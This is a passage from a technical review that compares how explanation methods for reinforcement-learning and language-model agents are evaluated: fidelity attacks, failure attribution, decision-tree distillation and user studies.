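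The score divides the damage by the length of the run. A run that covers 10% of the episode and loses half the possible reward scores log 5, or 1.61, while one that covers 1% and loses a tenth of the reward scores log 10, or 2.30. A method whose top steps lie scattered in short runs can therefore beat one that finds more damaging stretches. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a sliding window, which avoids this problem if every method uses the same window width.

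The test also closely matches how StateMask works, since both replace actions with random ones and measure the change in reward. That change is a reasonable measure of importance, but only StateMask was trained on it.

### StateMask against three other methods

Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten of their games. They give exact numbers for a related attack that disturbs the agent's actions at the highest-ranked 10% of steps. The table shows how much each attack lowered the winning rate, in percentage points, or, for CartPole and Pendulum, the reward. The ± figures are standard deviations over three repeats of 500 episodes.

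| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.90 ± 1.40 | 63.04 ± 3.44 | 0.40 ± 0.40 | 36.17 ± 1.15 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.93 ± 1.81 | 2.64 ± 0.60 | 14.80 ± 3.20 | 28.87 ± 1.21 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.37 ± 1.10 | 10.46 ± 0.97 | 24.57 ± 1.86 | 28.33 ± 1.76 |
| CartPole | 127.81 ± 13.82 | 78.98 ± 4.61 | 4.85 ± 6.64 | 0.50 ± 0.51 |
| Pendulum | 570.77 ± 1.13 | 58.84 ± 2.79 | 255.80 ± 15.92 | 135.23 ± 1.51 |
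| StarCraft II | 83.00 ± 7.21 | 70.00 ± 14.18 | 77.33 ± 5.69 | 72.00 ± 13.53 |
| Connect 4 | 35.37 ± 3.00 | 33.33 ± 1.56 | 26.30 ± 1.44 | 22.57 ± 1.40 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 17.24 ± 0.40 | 0.30 ± 0.23 | 8.07 ± 0.35 | 4.40 ± 0.25 |
| Breakthrough | 88.73 ± 1.62 | 6.53 ± 0.50 | 18.00 ± 1.00 | 18.90 ± 0.36 |
| DouDizhu | 29.94 ± 0.64 | 0.25 ± 1.71 | 18.60 ± 0.31 | 25.20 ± 0.76 |

StateMask ranked first in all ten games. Its lead was clear in seven of them, but within the noise in Kick-And-Defend, StarCraft II and Connect 4.

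The order of the other three methods is more informative, because the team had no stake in it. Kendall's W is 0.65 for all four methods but only 0.12 without StateMask, and random orders would give a value at least that high about 37% of the time. Many of the differences that change the order from game to game are far too large to be noise. For example, EDGE did much more damage than LazyMDP in Pong but almost none in DouDizhu, a card game, where LazyMDP came second.

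Cheng and colleagues attribute EDGE's poor results in StarCraft II and DouDizhu to the length of the episodes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because EDGE also came last in Tic-Tac-Toe, which lasts at most nine moves. Value-max probably failed in Pong because the state-value is highest when the agent has almost won the point, and random moves do little harm then.

The results also depend on how many steps the attack disturbs. When it covered 30% of steps instead of 10%, Value-max's result in Pong rose from 0.40 to 70.13. In StarCraft II, all four methods lowered the winning rate by 97 points at 30%, so the test could no longer separate them. Value-max also tied with StateMask in You-Shall-Not-Pass and beat it by 0.2 points in Kick-And-Defend.

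The team also used the explanations to improve the agents, by resuming training from the steps that each method chose. StateMask produced the largest gain in all seven games, but most gains were under 3 percentage points, and W for the other three methods was 0.08. LazyMDP helped more than EDGE in Pong (1.47 points against 1.13), the reverse of their order in the attack. The ranking also depended on the repair technique. With EDGE's older technique, which stores better actions in a look-up table, Value-max gained 0.75 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and StateMask gained 0.25.

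Connect 4 is one of the few comparisons in which only the agent changes. For the fully trained agent, the steps EDGE picked led to a gain of 2.00 points, compared with 1.47 for Value-max and 1.33 for LazyMDP. For an agent from halfway through training, the order reversed, with gains of 24.8 for EDGE, 35.8 for Value-max and 36.2 for LazyMDP. Value-max and LazyMDP are too close to separate in either case, but EDGE clearly moved from first to last.

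### When random choice wins

Liu and colleagues attacked a Pong agent in the 30 states that their Deep State Identifier ranked highest. The agent's winning rate fell by 77.67 points when the detector had learned from a single policy, and by 85.90 when it had learned from several. They list drops of 65.47 points for EDGE and 19.93 to 30.33 for four older methods, but they copied these figures from the EDGE paper instead of rerunning the methods.

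They then attacked agents that the detector had never seen, and added a comparison with 30 randomly chosen states.

| How the new agent differed | Random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 63.32 | 30.67 | 85.45 |
| Amount of training | 50.23 | 30.57 | 83.72 |
| Network architecture | 49.85 | 39.55 | 76.50 |

The single-policy detector did worse than random choice on all three kinds of agent, although it had been very effective on the agent it learned from. This fits the survey's warning about unfamiliar states. Random choice also did more damage here than the four older methods did in the EDGE paper, so either those methods were worse than random choice or results from different Pong agents aren't comparable.

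### RICE and the perfect ranking

RICE is meant to improve agents that have stopped learning. It restarts training from a mixture of ordinary starting points and steps that an explanation marks as critical, and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The explanation comes from a simplified version of StateMask, which maximizes the masked agent's reward plus a bonus for each masked step.

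Cheng and colleagues kept this training procedure fixed and varied the explanation method that identified the critical steps. The table shows the agents' final rewards or, for malware, the percentage of successful evasions.

| Task | Before | RICE | StateMask | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.44 | 3663.91 ± 20.98 | 3661.86 ± 19.95 | 3648.98 ± 39.06 |
| Walker2d | 3768.79 | 3982.79 ± 3.15 | 3982.67 ± 5.55 | 3969.64 ± 6.38 |
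| Reacher | −5.79 | −2.66 ± 0.03 | −2.69 ± 0.28 | −3.11 ± 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.09 | 2138.89 ± 3.22 | 2136.23 ± 0.49 | 2132.01 ± 0.76 |
| Selfish mining (cryptocurrency) | 14.36 | 16.56 ± 0.63 | 16.49 ± 0.46 | 15.09 ± 0.28 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −20.02 ± 0.32 | −20.07 ± 1.33 | −25.94 ± 2.34 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 17.03 ± 1.65 | 16.28 ± 2.33 | 11.72 ± 1.77 |
| Malware mutation | 42.20 | 57.53 ± 8.71 | 57.16 ± 8.51 | 48.60 ± 7.60 |

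The methods rank in the same order in all eight tasks, so Kendall's W is 1. But RICE's lead over StateMask is smaller than RICE's standard deviation in seven tasks, and smaller than StateMask's in the eighth, Reacher. If the two were equally good, RICE would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight, so it may have a real advantage, but one too small to matter.

The advantage over random steps is larger and depends on the task. On the four simulated robots (the first four rows), restarting from random steps gave 86% to 94% of RICE's improvement. On the four applications, it gave at most 42%, and it made the network defender worse. For the robots, most of the benefit evidently came from the new training procedure rather than the choice of steps to restart from.

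The team also tested AIRS and integrated gradients on the same four robots. Both ranked between random steps and StateMask every time, with AIRS ahead. Again, the ranking is perfect and the gaps are small. In Hopper, the best and worst of the five methods differ by only 15 points out of about 3,650.

The RICE paper reports that the simplified mask is about as faithful as StateMask in all eight tasks, but the StateMask paper had tested a very similar design on four poorly trained agents and found it less faithful. The RICE paper justifies the simplified mask by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own choice. This assumption can fail for a poor agent at exactly the steps where it makes its worst mistakes. The simplified mask then gets more reward by replacing those actions, so it marks the mistakes as unimportant. This is a serious concern because RICE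 is meant for imperfect agents, although the problem did not show up in the later fidelity scores.

### Rerunning a robot's task

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) compared a ranking based on reruns with one based on the immediate change in action. It studied OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy that produces robot movements from four inputs: an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction.

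The method splits a successful episode into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movements change. Each combination of a phase and an input, such as the wrist camera during the first phase, is a block. The method replaces a set of blocks with average values, reruns the task from the start and records whether the robot succeeds. It repeats this for many sets and calculates each block's Shapley value from the results. With 128 random orders of the blocks, this takes 1,664 to 3,200 runs per task.

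They tested the rankings on 30 simulated tasks by removing up to five of the top-ranked blocks (deletion) or keeping only those blocks (insertion). The deletion score summarizes how much success is lost, and the insertion score summarizes how much is recovered. Higher is better for both.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
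| Removing one block and rerunning | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA beat the ranking by immediate change on both deletion and insertion, and the 95% confidence intervals for the paired differences exclude zero. The ranking by immediate change takes less computation and still did much better than random order on deletion, where its advantage over random was about 74% as large as IMPACT-VLA's. On insertion, its advantage was only about 25% as large. IMPACT-VLA's lead over the phase-by-phase version isn't statistically clear, nor is its lead on deletion over removing one block at a time.

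The reruns also show why immediate changes can mislead. Among pairs of blocks from different phases that partly substituted for each other, replacing the earlier block raised the later one's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. A robot that loses its wrist camera early may then depend on information it would otherwise hardly need.

This evaluation also favours Kim and Park's method, because it uses the same reruns and the same average values as the Shapley calculation. They tried grey, blurred and noisy replacements, and the resulting rankings of blocks agreed fairly well, with a rho between 0.73 and 0.82. But they didn't test whether the methods would still rank in the same order with these replacements. They studied one policy, in simulation, and based the phases on a single successful run per task.

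### Finding the decisive error of a language-model agent

For agents built on language models, researchers usually look for the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. A correct step can therefore never be a decisive error, whereas StateMask can count a perfectly played return in Pong as decisive because a random move would have lost the point.

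The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the decisive errors by studying the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison since then. Its method uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces backwards and forwards from suspicious steps. In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooks one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19; DeFA correctly picks step 16.

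The comparison covers DeFA and seven other methods, each run on three language models. The second benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains errors that researchers inserted. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method found the exact step.

| Method | Who&When: GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max | Pro: GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 52.7 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
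| CockpitHAT | 42.9 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| DeepDebug | 38.6 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| AgentRx | 38.6 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 63.7 |
| Binary Search | 31.5 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 70.3 |
| Step-by-Step | 27.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| All-at-Once | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 |

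DeFA leads in every column. The other seven methods keep a similar order across the three models on Who&When (W = 0.82) but not on Pro (W = 0.27). Many gaps on Pro are no larger than the standard error of a single score, about 2.6 points for 300 failures at 70% accuracy.

How much the benchmark changes the ranking depends on the model. Between Who&When and Pro, the rho for all eight methods is 0.74 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.59 with GLM-5.2, but −0.10 with Qwen3.8-Max. With Qwen3.8-Max, All-at-Once, which shows the model the whole log and asks it to find the error, moves from last place to joint second.

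The ranking also changes if near misses count. With Qwen3.8-Max on Pro, AgentRx is last at finding the exact step but first, at 83.7%, when answers within one step count as correct. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Who&When, All-at-Once is last at finding the exact step but second at naming the responsible agent. When answers within three steps count, it is first at 72.8%, ahead of DeFA at 69.0%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step by that agent, so a method with higher agent accuracy may not have higher step accuracy.

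The information in the logs may matter as much as the choice of method. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) showed gains of up to 76.5% when methods had access to the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. Some newer methods, such as REFLECT, correct a suspected step and rerun the task, which directly tests whether the step meets the definition of a decisive error. Deng and colleagues mention these methods but leave them out of their comparison.

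## Comparisons of readable copies of a policy

Policy distillation produces a copy of an agent's policy that a person can read from start to finish, by training a small decision tree, linear rule or program to imitate the agent. The methods compared so far only score the agent's inputs or time steps. (TabularSHAP also fits trees to an agent's actions, but only to calculate its scores.) Researchers judge distilled copies by the reward they earn and by how easy they are to read. The ranking depends on the task and on how researchers measure readability.

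### How a copy learns to imitate

The simplest procedure is behaviour cloning. Researchers record the states that the original agent, the teacher, visits and the action it takes in each, then fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. A mistake by the tree can lead to a state that the recordings don't contain, where further mistakes are more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copy that errs with probability ε in the teacher's states can average up to T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a tree fitted this way to a Cart Pole agent earned 66 points out of a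 possible 500.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data in the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Record the teacher's states and actions, and fit a first copy to them.
2. Let the copy play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action the teacher would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new copy to all the data so far, and return to step 2.
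5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best in a final test.

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although some cost far more than others. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, follows the same loop but gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the most that the agent could lose by taking a single wrong action. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data so that states with large weights appear more often. For the agent that always goes right at the fork, the fork has a weight of 8.1 − 1 = 7.1. As with LazyMDP's score, lighting the lamp makes no difference.

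Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why the weights matter. The teacher walks left and earns T points by taking an exit just before the end. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state it visits except one, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches the far right end, which earns slightly less than T points. Ranking the two copies by agreement with the teacher therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by reward.

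On a version of Pong that gives the tree seven numbers about the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, later found that the two procedures' trees performed about equally well on Pong for a given number of nodes. Their teacher was a PPO agent, which has no Q-values, so they used the logarithms of its action probabilities instead. The weight VIPER gives each state then depends on how uneven those probabilities are, which may have little to do with how much reward depends on the choice of action. They also suggest that their different type of tree, or their limit on leaves instead of depth, might explain the result.

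A copy can score perfectly and still be unfaithful to the original policy. In a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never lost in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then checked the tree mathematically and found a starting position from which its paddle would oscillate and miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so anyone reading the tree to find the network's weaknesses would have wrongly attributed it to the network.

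### Forty thousand copies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled about 40,000 policies, using behaviour cloning, DAgger and the Q-weighted version. The copies belong to 15 classes: linear rules, ordinary trees and oblique trees in five sizes each (4 to 128 leaves), and neural networks in four sizes (two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units). An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, such as the ball's height. An oblique tree can test a combination, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. The comparison includes networks because a very small one might be easier to follow than a large tree.

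The tasks were classic control problems such as Cart Pole, simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, and Atari games. For the Atari games, the state lists object positions instead of pixels. Even a very short rule based on pixels could be meaningless to a reader, who can infer little about the game from the brightness of one pixel.

Testing thousands of policies on people would be far too expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two stand-ins for readability: the time a copy takes to choose an action and its size in bytes. The distinction between the two goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton asked whether a person could work through a model's calculations in a reasonable time. He pointed out that this could refer to the whole model or to the calculation behind one output, and that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of the path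 from its root to a leaf.

Run time also depends on software. In the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as plain Python programs but 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library. The tests were the same, so the threefold difference has nothing to do with readability. In the 2025 comparison, the team therefore first "unfolded" every copy, rewriting it as a plain program that spells out each operation. A network then becomes a long series of multiplications and additions, and can't use a fast routine that performs them all at once.

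Small networks earned the most reward on classic control tasks, and trees earned the most on Atari. No class had the best trade-off between reward and readability on every task. Trees may have done well on Atari because many decisions there depend on a threshold, such as whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

The type of tree also matters. In the 2024 experiments, oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the teacher in six of eight Atari games, while ordinary trees fell far short of it even with many nodes. Someone who tested only ordinary trees could easily have concluded that trees are unsuitable for Atari. Results can also differ widely within a group of tasks. On the simulated robots, the oblique trees matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper.

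*ReShap* compared trees with linear and logistic regression on two Atari games and one control task, and found that trees generally did best and linear regression worst. It didn't include small networks, so it can't confirm the result for classic control. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, so any class of copy could imitate it perfectly.

*ReShap* also shows that the two readability measures don't capture whether a tree's features mean anything to a reader. Its copies for the Atari games use 16 unnamed features that a neural network extracts from the screen. A short tree that tests whether feature 7 is below 0.3 would do well on both time and size, but a reader would learn very little from it. Lipton made the same point about models with anonymous inputs.

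### Quick to run, long to read

Kohler and colleagues found trees more readable than networks when they measured readability by run time, but a network could be more readable than a tree that earned a similar reward when they measured it by size.

Counting operations shows how this can happen. Lunar Lander has 8 inputs and 4 actions. The table compares two model sizes used in the study, a balanced tree with 128 leaves and a network with two hidden layers of four units each.

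| | Tree with 128 leaves | Network with two layers of four units |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one decision | 7 comparisons | 64 multiplications, plus additions |
| Length of the whole policy | 127 tests and 128 actions | 76 numbers |

The tree is much quicker to run than the network, although its full text is longer, because each decision follows only one path through the tree but uses every number in the network. An engineer who wants to know why the lander fired its left engine at one moment needs to read only the seven tests on that path. Someone checking that the lander will never fire the wrong engine near the ground may have to read all 127. Lipton had argued in general terms that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network.

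Neither measure establishes how readable oblique trees are. Kohler and colleagues argued in 2024 that a difference between two coordinates is easy to understand because it is a distance. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, consider oblique tests harder to read than simple conditions. An extra subtraction adds almost no computation, but how much harder it makes a test to read probably depends on the features. The meaning is obvious for the ball's height minus the paddle's height, but not for a joint angle minus a speed.

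One objection is that a computer's run time doesn't measure a person's understanding. Kohler and colleagues reply that their method gives results similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than networks. The 2019 study also gives some direct support for using run time. Its 15 participants traced Cart Pole policies by hand faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a network, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the task bearable.

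This support is narrow, however. Tracing a policy by hand is almost the same task as running it, so we would expect the two to agree, and a person can trace a decision correctly without understanding the agent's strategy. The same user studies also can't support both measures, because time and size give conflicting results for trees and networks. Neither measure accounts for the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people with little computing experience predicted an agent's actions better from text than from a tree.

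A more practical test is whether someone can read a copy well enough to correct it. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues saw that one of the six conditions in their Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent normally tracks the ball, so this works until the opponent stops moving. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and the program then handled a motionless opponent without retraining. Earlier research had reported this flaw in Pong agents, so the researchers knew what to look for, but finding and fixing it would have been much harder in a network.

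### What pruning changes

The size of a tree is partly a choice, because researchers can prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, pruned trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten control and robot tasks. They tried cutting off everything below a certain depth, and merging branches in which one action dominates. Their own method removes the branches that the agent visits least, runs the policy again, and undoes any cut that lowers the reward too far, since a rarely visited branch may handle an emergency. This method did best on most of the tasks.

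On the version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, their method produced these trees, among others:

| Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the original tree's reward and did better than trees about four times its size. Some of this may be luck, because the rewards vary a great deal and picking the best of many pruned trees tends to select one that scored above its own average.

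The starting trees show how much a copy's apparent quality depends on its teacher. On HalfCheetah, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 5,023 points, 56% of its teacher's 8,898. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for this robot had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, 96% of its teacher's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree looks like the worse copy even though it earned more. On ordinary Lunar Lander, their tree earned 233 points and its teacher only 149. The higher score is welcome if the tree is going to replace the network, but it makes the tree suspect as an explanation, because the tree must act differently from the teacher at moments that affect the landing.

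*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for policies computed from an exact model of the task, so it can calculate how much reward a smaller tree would lose, a guarantee that test runs can't give. In one example, a robot crosses a hillside grid to reach a repair site, with a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. The full tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out information that the best policy doesn't need, such as what to do in squares it never reaches, reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by up to 0.001 reduces it to five nodes, with which the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down.

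The guarantee covers only the reward, so individual actions can still be wrong. The five-node tree describes the main route accurately but sometimes sends the robot up where moving right would be safer. When Kinská and colleagues allowed a loss of 0.01, nearly half of their benchmark tasks needed only a single node, meaning one action was good enough throughout. Such tasks are of little use for comparing how readable different kinds of copy are.

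Pruning also improves one readability measure, size, more than the other, path length. Cutting a balanced tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 removes 97% of its text but only halves the path to a decision, from ten tests to five. Small networks could beat trees on size, so the ranking by that measure may depend on whether the trees were pruned. Neither of the 2026 papers repeats the comparison with small networks. Ringer and Tokic add that nobody has yet tested their measure, the number of leaves, on people, and that a larger tree with clearer features might be easier to read than a smaller one.

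## Comparisons judged by people

Several teams have shown explanations to people and tested what they then know about the agent, rather than relying on stand-ins such as the size of a tree. In one comparison of four very different methods, short videos of the agent clearly did best. The order of the other three is less certain and changes with the agent's goal, the question, and whether researchers count correct answers or ask for ratings.

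### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill or ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They then recruited 100 people online, showed them a game screen with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Each person used four explanation methods, in random order, and answered four questions with each.

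The example video showed what the agent did after a similar screen during its training. The reward forecast used words and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third explanation was a short text describing the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map. Each method received 400 answers. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

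| Method | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | 5 | | | |

If the answers were independent, each accuracy would have a standard error of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The video's lead is clear. The forecast's lead over the text is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. Neither the text nor SARFA differs reliably from guessing.

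The study had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one, and suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as the baseline instead. By that standard, the text explanation was close to a baseline, and SARFA did not beat it. SARFA was also the only method from another team. The reward forecast, for example, comes from Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025).

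### How the order changes

On "Lose a life", participants were more accurate with the reward forecast (50.5%) than with the video (about 45%). This was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the minus signs alone. On the other three goals, their average accuracy with the forecast was only about 30%.

The forecast's improvement on this goal is too large to be noise, but its 5.5-point lead over the video could easily be noise. Each figure is based on about 100 answers, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5.5 points would take around 1,300 answers per method.

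The other methods also did better on some goals than on others. The video reached 69.3% for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts but 40.5% for the dot-eater, which many people mistook for the hunter. The next-action text reached 46.5% on "Survive", but participants using it chose "Survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so part of this success came from a preference for that answer. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive than trying to die.

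With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think this happened because the features people consider important for a goal differ from the ones the network uses. But if people had answered at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about one time in three, so this result is weak evidence that the maps misled people.

Ranking the methods by participants' ratings also changes their order. On all three rating questions, participants rated the video highest, followed by the text, SARFA and the forecast. The forecast therefore came last despite having the second-highest accuracy, and Spearman's rho between the accuracy and rating orders is 0.4. The forecast was the most technical explanation, since understanding it requires some idea of what a reward is and how an agent uses it.

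The choice of question probably mattered most. The video and the forecast both concern the agent's future, and so does its goal. If Towers and colleagues had asked what the agent would do next, the text would have contained the answer directly and should have ranked first.

### What each question rewards

Gyevnar and Towers describe five measures for people who want to check or debug an agent, and illustrate them with a soldier in a small grid world who protects a villager from skeletons. The soldier's next action is to move north, its sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its goal is to keep the villager safe. If the villager stood three tiles closer, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton instead. An explanation can reveal any one of these facts without the others.

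| Measure | What participants do | What it favours | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Predict the next action or actions | Explanations of the current choice | Excludes explanations that state the action; some actions are easy to guess |
| Goal prediction | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Explanations of long-term behaviour | Excludes explanations that state the goal; needs an agent trained for each goal |
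| Sub-goal prediction | Say what the agent will try to do over the next few actions | Explanations of short-term plans | No agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
| Counterfactual prediction | Find a change to the state that would change the action | Policies that people can work through, such as decision trees | Excludes explanations that already describe such a change |
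| Time taken | Answer any of the questions above | Explanations that are quick to use | Very noisy |

Gyevnar and Towers suggest that when people work alongside an agent, evaluators measure the team's score, how often its members get in one another's way, and how long the task takes. Puri and colleagues used this type of test when they measured how well people solved chess puzzles with SARFA's help. A good team score doesn't prove the explanation helped, because the team might have done as well without it.

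All the debugging measures test what people can predict or how fast they answer. Rachum and colleagues point out that none tests whether anyone can fix the agent, so they propose a test in which a coding agent attempts the repair.

### Saliency maps against reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars, a chart that splits each Q-value by source of reward:

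Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the part that comes from source c. When the lamp over the fork in the path is lit, the bars for going right would show 50 from the lamp and 8.1 from the treasure. Those for going left would show 50 from the lamp and 1 from the coin. A reader can see at a glance that the lamp doesn't affect the choice.

The team brought 124 people without AI training into a lab and divided them into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, each a choice of which of four targets to attack. They predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

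The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 studies. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The advantage for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Only eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side, and all of them had seen reward bars. The agent had learned to expect these penalties in training, when it sometimes attacked at random, although it now hit its own side only when it had no other option. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps.

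No explanation was consistently best for predicting attacks. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At another decision, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent attended to its own health. The ranking of the explanations changed from one state to the next, even though the game, the agent and the participants stayed the same.

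More information also slowed people down. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues caution that the time limits may have affected what people learned, and that the results may not hold for more complex games.

### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map or a set of reward bars explains a single state, so someone has to decide which states people see. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested how much this decision matters. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people five clips of each.

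Some participants saw clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that favours states with a large gap between the best and second-best Q-values and skips near-duplicates. The others saw clips from randomly chosen moments. Half of each group also saw a saliency map laid over the clips.

Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them. Without saliency maps, the HIGHLIGHTS group averaged 2.5 points for picking objects, compared with 1.5 for the group shown random clips. It also chose the better agent 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to picking objects or choosing agents.

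The maps still helped with one question, as people who saw them noticed more often that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips more often identified goals such as eating power pills. This supports the idea that the best method depends on the question, because the same people answered both questions about the same agents.

The ranking may also depend on who is answering. Seventeen participants in the task of choosing between agents had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips with saliency maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the clips alone. Each group had only four or five such people, so the difference is worth testing in another study but doesn't establish an effect.

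*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) is a follow-up that used reward bars instead of saliency maps. It tested 127 people on a driving task and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants compared pairs of rewards, such as speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Reward bars helped in both tasks, but HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man.

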